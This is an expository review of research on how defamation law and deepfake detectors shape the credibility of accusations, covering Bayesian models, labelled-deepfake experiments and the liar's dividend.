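### Lawsuits as a filter

Defamation law makes people pay for publishing false statements that damage someone's reputation. *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (Arbel and Mungan 2019) argues that reputational harm depends on the audience, which may trust an accusation more when it knows that lying is expensive. This challenges lawyers' general assumption that a stricter law protects reputations better.

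In their example, 100 restaurants all claim to use organic ingredients, but only 80 do. Each restaurant has one prospective diner, who will go if the chance that the claim is false is at most 40 per cent. On the way, the diner meets a former employee who knows the truth. Of the 100 former employees, 60 are honest, 20 would mildly enjoy damaging their old boss, and 20 have a serious grudge.

With no defamation law, all 40 dishonest reviewers condemn the restaurant whatever its quality. Diners hear 52 bad reviews, of which 20 are true. Because false reviews are so common, a bad review means a 38 per cent chance that the restaurant is bad. Diners tolerate that risk and go anyway, so the lies do no harm.

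A strict law deters the 20 with a mild grudge from lying, but not the other 20. Diners now hear only 36 bad reviews, of which 20 are true, so a bad review has about a 56 per cent chance of being true and diners stay away. Sixteen good restaurants lose their customers, whereas none did without the law. Arbel and Mungan call this a "seesaw dynamic", in which fewer falsehoods make each remaining one more credible.

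The strict law helps good restaurants if diners are more cautious. With no law, diners with a tolerance of 30 per cent would avoid all 52 badly reviewed restaurants, including 32 good ones. The strict law would halve the number of good restaurants they avoid. Diners as a group also gain from the strict law in the original example. Their tolerance of 40 per cent implies that a bad meal harms them one and a half times as much as a good meal benefits them, so avoiding 20 bad meals outweighs missing 16 good ones. Arbel and Mungan argue that strict law doesn't always protect reputations, not that it always damages them, and they accept that it would do good where people are too suspicious to go out at all. Where the balance is uncertain, they would favour free speech.

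### Judicial error and the Laffer curve

In the restaurant example, honest critics have nothing to fear because courts never punish a true review. The formal version in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences* (Arbel and Mungan, 2023) shows that judicial errors often make both very lax and very strict defamation rules worse than moderate ones. This is a Laffer curve, a term from tax policy, where a rate of zero raises no revenue, a rate of 100 per cent may also raise none because nobody bothers to earn, and the rate that raises the most is somewhere in between.

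Suppose, in the restaurant example, that damages are enormous and that courts sometimes mistake a true review for a false one. An honest former employee gains nothing by warning diners, so even a small risk of ruin is enough to make her write something polite instead. Those with a mild grudge do the same. Only the 20 with a serious grudge still condemn restaurants, and they do so regardless of the truth. Four of their 20 targets are bad, the same one-in-five proportion as among all restaurants. A bad review is therefore uninformative, and so is a polite one, because 16 of the other 80 restaurants are also bad. Reviews were somewhat informative with no law and more informative under a moderately strict one, but an extremely strict law makes them worthless.

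In *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* (Arbel and Mungan, 2019), an earlier version of the model, the best law depends on how competent the courts are. If judges are good enough at telling frivolous claims from sound ones, the best law leads to a separating equilibrium, in which people always speak accurately and the audience can therefore tell the cases apart. If judges are worse than that, lawmakers have to weigh false accusations against the silencing of true ones and the cost of litigation. *Regulating Information with Bayesian Audiences* (Mungan and Arbel, 2019) analyses a version in which strict sanctions could deter every false statement, but moderate ones are often still better.

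If practical or constitutional limits rule out a moderate law, Arbel and Mungan find that the best standard is laxer for a Bayesian audience than for a naive one. A naive audience believes an accusation to the same degree whatever the law, so each lie that the law prevents is a clear gain for its target. With a Bayesian audience, preventing some lies makes the remaining ones more believable, which offsets part of the gain. A lax law also does less damage than it seems to, because this audience discounts what it hears.

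In *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (2019), Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat independently built a similar model at about the same time. They call the added credibility a "warming effect", in contrast with the chilling effect that lawyers usually worry about, and argue that liability can increase the amount of speech as well as its quality. A tenant with a true complaint has little reason to publish it if nobody will believe her, and more reason if readers know that liars must pay damages. Hemel and Porat also agree that a law friendlier to plaintiffs may hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

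Hemel and Porat end by considering "self-tailored" law, in which speakers or victims choose the liability rules that apply to them. A speaker who volunteered for heavy damages would be offering something like a bond, and the audience would presumably also notice which speakers had declined to do so.

### Testing whether audiences think about the law

All of this requires ordinary people to reason about a speaker's incentives. They may not know the law or may not think of it when they read the news. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain others' behavior by their character and neglect the pressures on them. Arbel's *The Credibility Effect* tested the idea with two experiments.

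For the first experiment, Arbel recruited 200 Americans online and analysed the responses of the 186 who passed attention checks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions of an imaginary state. In one, people who made false accusations, and only those people, were likely to be sued and pay substantial damages, while in the other this was unlikely. Participants then read four accusations, each in a different medium, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be true.

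| Medium | Accusation | Mean rating, strict law | Mean rating, weak law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | An accountant embezzled money | 73.5 | 62.7 |
| Television news | A contractor paid a bribe | 66.1 | 52.8 |
| Blog | A woman sought compromising facts about the mayor | 61.1 | 50.9 |
| Social media | A former employee stole from her employer | 59.2 | 51.8 |

Ratings averaged about 10 points (19 per cent) higher under the strict law, and the difference was statistically significant in each of the four cases. The written explanations suggest that many participants followed the logic of the models. One reasoned that a newspaper would not risk printing something so serious without researching it. Under the weak law, participants tended to say they had no way of knowing whether the report was true, and only a few took the law's weakness as a reason to disbelieve it.

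Arbel had to tell participants about the law in order to vary it, which may have made them think about it much more than they usually would. Every group was told something about the law, so it is impossible to say whether the strict law raised trust or the weak one lowered it. The participants were also more educated than Americans generally. The experiment shows that people can make the inference when they are told about the law, and its estimate of 10 points is best read as the effect of a sharp and well-publicized contrast.

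The second experiment tried to remove the prompting. Two hundred people, about half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom, rated how likely four accusations were to be true before anyone mentioned the law. Arbel then asked them to suppose that the accusation was false and to estimate the target's chance of winning a lawsuit. People who thought the target had a better chance of winning had also found the accusation somewhat more credible. The correlation was 0.21, so one rating accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

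That link is weak, and it may not reflect reasoning about law, since some people give high numbers to every question. Arbel doubts this explanation because the two sets of ratings had different distributions, but that doesn't rule it out. For a newspaper story about a politician, the correlation was close to zero. Arbel suggests this may be because American law gives the press wide latitude on public figures. American and British participants gave almost identical estimates of the chance of winning, despite living under different defamation laws, so comparing the two countries could not settle the matter.

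### The people who do not sue

Arbel also asked participants in the first experiment to rate, from 0 to 100, the statement that the accused woman's failure to sue the blogger would mean she was guilty. The average rating was 52.6 under the strict law and 16.2 under the weak one.

The 36-point gap is more than three times the difference in how much the two groups believed the blog post. Part of it may come from the wording, which states a harsh conclusion and asks participants whether they agree. But Bayes' rule predicts a gap in the same direction. Suppose that after an accusation the audience thinks the target is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and that under a strict law 70 per cent of innocent targets sue but only 10 per cent of guilty ones do. If no lawsuit comes, the odds of guilt triple, since 0.9 / 0.3 is 3, and belief in guilt rises to 75 per cent. Under a weak law, where perhaps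 10 per cent of the innocent and 2 per cent of the guilty would sue, the absence of a lawsuit raises it only to 52 per cent.

Arbel's result suggests that the chance to clear one's name by suing, which defenders of defamation law often cite, harms anyone who cannot use it, and that the harm grows as the law gets stronger. An innocent person may be unable to afford a lawyer or may dread repeating the accusation in court.

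Detectors could have the same effect on people in videos. Once a reliable test is cheap, an audience may expect an innocent letting agent to produce a report showing that the video is fake. Agents who don't know that the test exists, or whose only copy is a phone recording of somebody else's screen, would look worse for not having a report. Participants in Arbel's experiments did not judge a case like this, and the analogy holds only to the extent that the audience believes innocent people can easily get a video tested.

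### From lawsuits to detectors

Lawsuits and detectors both remove some falsehoods, so an audience that knows this has reason to trust what remains. They differ in ways that matter for the person in the video.

A detector flags individual files, so the 171 innocent agents shown in the fakes it flags recover their reputations with everyone who accepts the finding. Defamation law works mostly by deterring lies, and a verdict on a lie that does appear may take years. A detector therefore helps targets more than the restaurant example suggests, provided that the flag stays attached to the video.

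A court that punishes true statements silences witnesses, while a detector that flags real recordings discredits evidence that already exists. Suppose engineers tune a detector to catch 99 per cent of fakes, and as a result it also flags 30 per cent of real recordings. An unflagged video would then be 97 per cent reliable as evidence of guilt, but 30 of the 100 guilty agents who were really filmed could cite the flag in their defence to their employers. A flagged video would leave belief in the agent's guilt at 17.5 per cent, so innocent agents whose fakes the detector caught would also face extra suspicion. The trade-off between the two errors resembles Arbel and Mungan's Laffer curve. Their preference for laxity doesn't carry over directly, because in the table of catch rates a weaker detector is better for innocent targets only if it is weak enough for people to ignore.

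The threat of a lawsuit can deter false accusations, including a false caption on genuine footage. A detector would not flag that footage, because it tests only whether the footage is synthetic. A viewer who takes the missing flag as a sign that the story is true infers more than the detector tested.

How people read a missing flag remains uncertain. Arbel and Mungan think that ignorance of the rules matters less than one might expect, because even a vague or mistaken sense that lying has become riskier is enough to set off the seesaw. Ignorance can also enlarge the effect. In a 1999 survey that Arbel cites, 43 per cent of consumers wrongly thought that only completely safe drugs could be advertised to them, and people who overrate a safeguard in this way will also overrate whatever gets past it. But Arbel also reviews contrary evidence that shoppers trust food-label claims the US regulator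 did not check about as much as those it did. If viewers are like those shoppers, an unflagged fake leaves their belief at 37 per cent, and the detector can only help the innocent.

### Forgers who respond

In the examples so far, forgers make the same fakes whether or not anybody checks them. Goodfellow (2019) pointed out in *A Research Agenda* that they can easily do better by uploading many candidate fakes from anonymous accounts, seeing which ones the detector misses and spreading only those. He wrote that an image with the detector's approval would be "even more credible than if no fake detector existed".

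If each forger in the letting example makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, about 65 per cent of forgers get a fake through. Only 46 per cent of the agents in unflagged videos are then guilty, so employers who understood this and dismissed agents only when the probability of guilt was above 50 per cent would go back to dismissing nobody. Employers who still trust the advertised catch rate of 90 per cent believe the figure is 84 per cent, and they dismiss 124, instead of 19, of the 190 innocent agents who were faked. They may not discover their error for a long time, because evidence that a dismissed agent was innocent seldom emerges.

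A courtroom gives a liar no such chance to rehearse, and here the analogy with defamation law breaks down to the detector's disadvantage.

Forgers may also produce more fakes if passing a detector makes a fake more convincing. A signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver decides how to act on it, can capture this. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to such a game. The sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, and the detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the message is false than when it is true. The paper's intended application is computer security, especially decoy machines that defenders disguise as real ones to waste an attacker's time.

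In a model where the receiver has a deception detector, the sender provably never reveals the truth completely in equilibrium. When the receiver begins with a strong enough opinion, the detector's alarm makes no difference, which matches the employers who dismiss only above 84 per cent. Numerical results suggest that a better detector never hurts receivers and, more surprisingly, sometimes benefits deceptive senders.

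Suppose two possible facts are equally likely, mistakes about either are equally harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of lies without ever flagging the truth. In equilibrium the sender lies ten times out of eleven. A message that raises no alarm is then true only half the time, so it gives the receiver no information about which fact holds. A receiver who expected truth and lies in equal numbers would think such a message was 91 per cent likely to be true. The detector is still very useful to the receiver, who now guesses wrong once in eleven times instead of once in two.

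Something similar could happen among the letting agents. Without a detector, a fake cannot make anyone lose a job at the 50 per cent threshold, so there is little point in making one. With the detector, each fake has a one in ten chance of succeeding. If forgers responded by targeting 11 per cent of agents instead of 2 per cent, belief after an unflagged video would fall from 84 to 50 per cent, and about 106 innocent agents would appear in unflagged fakes. Employers at the threshold might dismiss many of them. The larger number of victims would remain after unflagged videos had lost their extra credibility.

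This game is harsher than real life because it has no honest senders. The letting example includes 100 people who filmed real misconduct and want to be believed, and Arbel and Mungan's separating equilibrium depends on speakers like these. Pawlick and his co-authors find that detectors tuned to catch lies, even if they raise more false alarms, induce the sender to tell the truth at least half the time when the stakes are equal. Detectors tuned to avoid false alarms, which a platform would choose if it never wanted to flag a genuine video, induce lying at least half the time.

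Goodfellow expects that fakes will eventually become statistically identical to real recordings if forgers have enough data and computing power. A detector that examines only the content would then do no better than chance, and belief in every video would return to 37 per cent. Goodfellow suggests that signing real recordings cryptographically might be more useful. In the letting example, a missing signature lowers belief in a video, whereas a missing flag raises it. Suppose that half of the people who film real misconduct use a signing camera, and that no forger can obtain a trusted signature. Belief in an unsigned video then falls from 37 to 24 per cent, because some of the genuine recordings are now signed. With the 30 per cent threshold, no innocent agent shown in a fake now loses a job, and with the 50 per cent threshold none did before. The witnesses who filmed 50 guilty agents with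 ordinary phones are worse off, because their recordings are now easier to dismiss.

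## Experiments on labelled fakes and on false denials

In the letting example, an audience that accepted a detector's finding went back to its original opinion of the agent. Real people may not do so, because psychologists have often found that false information continues to influence people after it is corrected. If deepfakes have this effect, their targets will still suffer some of the damage even when everyone believes an accurate label.

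### A confession in a bar

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested labelled deepfakes in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They preregistered each experiment, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. They made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before.

Two of the experiments concerned John Carter, a fictional local government official. American participants watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which Carter admits taking a bribe. To make the fake, the researchers filmed an actor and used software to replace his face with another actor's. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for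 someone with no evidence. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

The first experiment had 175 participants. Before watching the video, 75 of them read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Their guilt ratings averaged 0.87, close to "maybe yes", while the 100 people in the control group averaged −0.40. The gap is nearly one standard deviation, which psychologists would call a large effect.

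Afterwards, 52 of the 75 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and the average guilt rating among those 52 was also 0.87. In their written explanations, 28 of the 52 relied on the content of the video to conclude that Carter was guilty, as did 12 of the 100 people in the control group. The warned participants also thought Carter less suitable for a public position, rating his unsuitability at 1.45 on the same scale, against 0.13 in the control group. The letting agent's employer faced a similar question.

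The second experiment divided 275 participants into seven groups of 34 to 48 people. Some watched the fake, and others watched a real recording of an actor speaking the same lines. Before the video, they saw either no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or the specific warning from the first experiment. The table shows each group's average guilt rating and, in brackets, how many people judged Carter guilty because of what they saw in the video.

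| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 2.14 (32 of 37) | 0.73 (25 of 40) | 0.62 (16 of 34) |
| Real | 2.18 (35 of 39) | 1.49 (32 of 39) | 1.29 (25 of 38) |
| Control | −0.29 (5 of 48) | – | – |

Without a warning, the fake was as damaging as the real recording, raising guilt ratings 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning cut this effect to 0.91 points, a reduction of just over 60 per cent. But nearly half of the people who saw this warning still judged Carter guilty based on the video.

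The general warning did not make people more likely to identify the fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the ratings of people who watched the real recording. Viewers seem to have become less willing to draw conclusions from any video, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 223 people in Britain and changed nearly everything about the story. In a two-minute video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. They generated the fake with AI from a three-minute recording of an actress telling an unrelated story. People who watched the fake after a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether anyone had seen Palmer eating a burger. People who watched the real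 version without a warning averaged 2.00. Thirty of the 50 people who saw the fake with a warning thought it was a deepfake. Those 30 averaged 0.67, and half of them still cited the video as their reason for believing the story.

### What the ratings may mean

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear for the claim that videos influence people who know they are fake, because the groups were small, especially in the second experiment. In that experiment, the difference between the warned group and the control group could plausibly be anywhere from trivial (0.14 standard deviations) to very large (1.05). Among the 47 people in it who saw either warning and accepted that the video was fake, the average was 0.43 standard deviations, and the plausible range began at 0.03.

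Not everyone who accepted the warning felt certain. When Clark and Lewandowsky sorted people's answers, they grouped "maybe" with "probably" and "definitely". Suppose that a viewer is 70 per cent sure that the confession is fake, and would think Carter 30 per cent likely to be corrupt if the video did not exist. If a real confession would prove his guilt, the probability that he is guilty is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 per cent. This viewer could reasonably answer "maybe yes" and give the confession as the reason, which would reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than continued influence.

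The averages in the first experiment are puzzling, and uncertainty about whether the video was fake cannot explain them. The 52 people who accepted that the video was fake gave the same average rating as all 75, so the other 23 must have averaged about 0.87 too. People who thought the confession might be genuine should have been surer of Carter's guilt, as they were in the later experiments. In the second experiment, the average was 0.43 for those who accepted the warning and about 1.1 for those who did not. In the third, the averages were 0.67 and about 1.6.

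Some participants may have been judging a character in a story. Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. Film audiences will call a character guilty of a crime even though they know it never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that a fake video inside a fictional scenario may have confused people about what counted as evidence. They reply that none of the written explanations showed such confusion, and that participants discussed the evidence as it stood within the story. But someone who treated the whole scenario as fiction might have written the same explanation.

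The third experiment also had no control group, so nobody knows how people would have rated Palmer if they had not heard her confess. The warned viewers' ratings could be compared only with those of people who saw the real video and with the midpoint of the scale. The control groups in the bribery experiments averaged a little below 0, so the midpoint may be a fair stand-in for a control group, but people may be readier to believe that a vegan ate a burger than that an official took a bribe.

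### An accusation by a woman who never spoke

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) dealt with two of these weaknesses in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Their team, which included both researchers from the bribery experiments, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants in groups of about 250, including a control group.

Participants read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash that left a woman with fractured ribs. A witness had seen a white car speeding away, and a local politician named Christian Whittaker had complained publicly about the road. The control group read only this. Everyone else then watched an AI-generated clip of a woman telling a podcast interviewer that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Whittaker did not appear in the clip. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video was a flagged deepfake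 and that its content was "likely to be false".

Every group that saw the video gave higher guilt ratings than the control group, including viewers who had read the warning. The warning lowered the ratings and accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation among people who saw the video. With groups this large, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the pattern in the earlier experiments, but the fictional frame still is. The phrase "likely to be false" also leaves some room for reasonable suspicion.

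The researchers also tested whether a warning would work better when viewers had another reason to distrust the speaker. In the first experiment, some participants heard the woman speak with a British accent and others with an Indian one. Because earlier research had found that listeners often rate foreign-accented witnesses as less credible, the team expected the Indian-accented accusation to do less harm. It did slightly more harm, and people were less likely to recognise it as fake. The team suggests that listeners notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. Among people who had read no warning, those who suspected a fake gave lower guilt ratings when the accent was British, but barely lower ones when it was Indian.

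In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Anyone who fully believed the warning would have had no reason to care which she was, because she never said the words. The unflattering introduction reduced guilt ratings, but the warning lowered them much more when the woman was introduced as a doctor, probably because there was more suspicion to remove. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions only halved the effect of the video, compared with an unlabelled accusation by the doctor.

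Spearing and colleagues draw on a common explanation for continued influence, that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. The briefing does not identify the driver, but the podcast does. The warning takes that answer away without replacing it, so people keep using it. The result somewhat surprised the researchers, because corrections often remove the effect of false information on people's general impression of someone. They suggest that an accusation about a specific incident leaves a gap that is harder to fill.

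If this is right, the letting firm should tell its clients both that the video is fake and that a former colleague made it after a quarrel. Otherwise they will wonder why anyone would go to such trouble, and some may suppose that the agent did something to provoke it. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether warnings work better when they explain a forger's possible motive or how someone detected the fake, but they did not test this themselves.

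Participants who had read the warning also thought the voiceover less reliable, so doubt had spread from the fake to the material around it. This is the opposite of the credibility effect, in which people trust whatever a safeguard lets through. However, participants saw only one video, so they had no unlabelled videos to compare with it.

### Real politicians over a week

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of fictional characters. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults for about a week in 2021 and reported the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova describes the experiments in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Participants answered questions at the start, two days later and three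 days after that. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The fall was greatest among people who had supported the politicians beforehand, since the others already had little respect for them. Americans who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi but did not find her words any more believable. The videos did not change people's political views, so Americans did not think better of the rioters after hearing Pelosi defend them.

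Participants who read a fact-check straight after the video were even less likely to believe the footage, but the fact-check did nothing to restore the politicians' reputations. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect. The passage of time reduced the damage more than either intervention, and most of it had disappeared by the end of the week. Harm that lasts a few days may not matter much to a politician between elections, but it would matter to a letting agent whose employer decides on the Monday after the video appears.

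This experiment does not prove that a known fake harms its target, because people who call a political video unbelievable do not always mean that someone fabricated it. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, analysed what 601 people wrote after watching political deepfakes. Those who distrusted a plausible one mostly blamed the politician's insincerity, so they could accept that the politician had said the words and doubt that the politician meant them. An American who decided that Pelosi was pandering to the other side might have given the video a low rating and thought less of her while wrongly believing that she had said the words.

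Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, argue that researchers should measure separately whether people find a message credible and whether they come to believe what it claims. They showed 802 Austrians a social media post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version was authentic, one paired authentic footage with a misleading caption, one used simple editing to strengthen a false claim, and one was a deepfake that stated the claim outright. People rated the edited video and the deepfake low in credibility, but both still left viewers with a false belief. The deepfake also worsened their opinion of von der Leyen. A detector that only confirmed these viewers' doubts might therefore have added little.

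### A fact-check that repaired the damage

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened participants' attitudes and feelings towards the politician and reduced their intention to vote for them. Crude edits did as much harm as AI-generated fakes, but text-only fakes did no such harm. Reading a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm and could eliminate it.

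The contrast with the Pelosi and Buma videos most likely arose because belief played a different part in each case. Voters know that politicians sometimes take bribes or have affairs, so a fake scandal can do harm by convincing people, and a fact-check that changes their minds removes the cause of the harm. Viewers already found the Pelosi and Buma speeches hard to believe, so their opinions probably fell for a reason that further disbelief would not undo, such as a new association between the politician and extreme views.

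The fact-checks may also have corrected different things. Hameleers and his colleagues gave people a point-by-point refutation of the statements in the videos. A reader who learns that a claim about the Capitol riot is wrong has no reason to think better of the politician who seemed to make it, unless the correction makes it equally clear that she never said it. In a fabricated scandal, the accusation is that the event happened, so a correction showing that it didn't also clears the person accused.

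A fact-check also tells people more than a warning does. Participants in the bribery and hit-and-run experiments read a sentence or two before the video and were not told afterwards what had really happened. A newspaper's account of a fake normally gives reasons for calling it fake, which readers can use to replace the video's false account. This explanation fits the theory of continued influence, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments compared a bare label with a full fact-check of the same video.

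For the person in a fake, the kind of correction may matter more than its accuracy. If a detector and a journalist both correctly identify the fake, the evidence so far suggests that the journalist's correction, which gives reasons, is more likely to repair the person's reputation. European law requires only that a deepfake be labelled as one.

### Real recordings with a false label

The bribery experiments also tested the effect of wrongly flagging a genuine recording, as a detector might. Some participants read that the video was a deepfake before watching the real actor confess. On average, they thought the video was probably fake, rating it 0.97 on the scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.33 among people who saw it without a warning. The false warning also lowered guilt ratings from 2.18 to 1.29, and the number who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 35 of 39 people to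 25 of 38.

In the vegan experiment, the same false warning did not make readers significantly more likely to think that the real video of Palmer was fake. Their guilt ratings fell only from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that chance could explain.

The written answers suggest why. Many people who accepted that a labelled video was fake explained their judgement by pointing to flaws in it. In the vegan experiment, 24 of 30 mentioned something they had seen, and only 6 mentioned the warning. Viewers seem to respond to a label by checking the video themselves. This protects genuine recordings from false labels, as long as the recordings look clean, but true labels may persuade fewer people as the flaws in fakes disappear. The fakes in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody has repeated the tests with a flawless one.

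### Politicians who cry fake

Officials and platforms sometimes mislabel a recording by mistake, but a guilty person can do it on purpose. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether this helps politicians keep support. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The researchers then showed some participants a response they had invented for the politician, and everyone rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to that politician.

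The experiments tested two kinds of false denial. In one, the politician called the story false and misleading and stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays. In the other, the politician blamed opponents for spreading it. Both worked against a written report. Compared with silence, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read the report and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

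False denials of video mostly failed. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents just after the November 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues think this may be because partisan feeling was running higher than usual or because people had learned more about deepfakes. In early 2021, 22 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 per cent by late 2022. The wording may have made the lies about video less effective, because the politician had to allege that somebody had fabricated the footage, but could respond to a transcript by simply denying the story.

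So in 2021 and 2022 a real recording still had much of the effect it had in Hyska's town before anyone there had heard of deepfakes. Generating a convincing video has since become easy and familiar, so a claim that a recording is fake may no longer sound as far-fetched as it did in 2021.

In three of the experiments, the false denials raised support for the politician in most tests without measurably changing belief in the story. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question about belief was unclear, so in the last experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. This time the denials lowered belief from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. The researchers still leave open the possibility that some people reward a politician who fights back whether or not they believe the denial. If so, the politician would keep some of the added support even after the recording was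 proved real.

A fact-check might cancel the support a politician gains by falsely claiming misinformation. In one experiment, the gain vanished among participants who read a statement rejecting the claim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there was little gain to cancel. The false claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

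Calling the story fake also worked better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations, when the scandal was reported in text. It did not clearly work better than a plain denial. Mentioning misinformation may therefore add little, and part of the liar's dividend may be the long-standing benefit of denying wrongdoing.

### An apology as the alternative

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

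On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the false deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The claim also made people more likely to think the footage had been manipulated, but this belief explained only about 0.20 points of the claim's 1.22-point advantage over the apology. The rest came from some other difference between the two statements, and the obvious candidate is that the apology admits the fault. A viewer who sees slurred speech may suspect tiredness or illness until the politician admits to drinking.

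Because every group read a response, it is unclear whether the lie raised the politicians' standing or the apology lowered it. This uncertainty makes the result easier to reconcile with the American experiments, where false claims about video were mostly no better than silence. Grohmann and colleagues offer other explanations for the difference. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German participants knew neither the politicians nor the incidents. They also could not vote for either politician, so their ratings had no consequences for them.

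For one of the two politicians, participants in the apology group had just read an apology accepting that the footage was real, yet they still gave the video an average rating of 4.09, where 4 meant undecided about whether someone had manipulated it.

### Questions about other people

In all these experiments, the researchers asked participants for their own judgement of whether Carter was guilty, whether Whittaker was the driver, or whether a politician was worth voting for. They did not ask what other people would believe, or give participants a decision whose outcome depended on other people's beliefs. The experiments tested for deception, influence by recordings that participants knew were fake, and doubt about real recordings, but not for the harm that the letting agent suffered.

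Schiff and colleagues came closest to measuring what people think others believe. As a check, they asked respondents whether the scandal was damaging to the politician's reputation. The answers were only weakly correlated with whether respondents believed the scandal themselves (0.14, and 0.06 among those who paid close attention). Apparently, people could easily think a story would hurt someone without believing it. This is the employer's state of mind, though the question did not cover how many others would believe the story or what they would do.

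Continued influence affects the employer's calculation. Suppose that clients responded to a labelled video as participants in the second bribery experiment did, so that 47 in every 100 still thought the agent guilty. If one in three of those people left, the letting firm would lose about 16 clients, and it was better off dismissing the agent once it expected to lose more than 15. An employer who knew this research and predicted the clients' reactions correctly could therefore still dismiss an innocent agent. If clients responded as Dan's participants did to the fact-check, the same employer would have little reason to dismiss the agent.

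Researchers could test the employer's side of this cheaply by asking people who had read a warning to guess how many others who read it would still judge Carter guilty. The right answer in that experiment was 16 of 34. Guesses of 25 or 30 would mean that people overestimate the damage that remains after a label, and an employer who made the same mistake would dismiss employees too readily.

A second test could ask participants to decide whether to keep Carter on. All of them would learn that the video was fake and that the voters had received the same finding. Half would be told that each voter received it privately, and the other half that the voters received it at a public meeting where everyone saw everyone else receive it. Participants' own beliefs about the video should be the same in both groups. If the coordination models are right, and voters care about siding with one another, more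 participants in the public-meeting group would keep Carter on.

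## Surveys and market episodes in which people act on what others may believe

Survey researchers have long asked people how they think others will react, a question missing from the experiments on labelled fakes. Most people think media influences others more than it influences them, a tendency known as third-person perception. An employer with this tendency may overestimate how many clients will believe a fake video.

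### Davison's hypothesis

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) that people who see a persuasive message expect it to influence others more than themselves, and may act on that expectation. A message can therefore have consequences even if it persuades nobody. Davison thought this might help to explain censorship, since censors rarely admit to being influenced by the material and worry instead about people with "impressionable minds".

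One incident that led Davison to the hypothesis occurred at Iwo Jima in the Second World War. Japan aimed leaflets at black American soldiers, saying it had no quarrel with them and that they should give up or desert. There was no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but commanders withdrew the unit the next day. If the leaflets were the reason, they influenced only the officers, who expected them to influence the men. The officers knew who had written the leaflets, so a perfect detector of enemy propaganda would have given them no new information.

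Davison's own evidence was slight, mainly anecdotes and four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. In *The Third Person Effect*, Monck quotes a larger example that Davison took from two American opinion polls in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the Nazis' mass killing of Jews had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. In one of the polls, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change.

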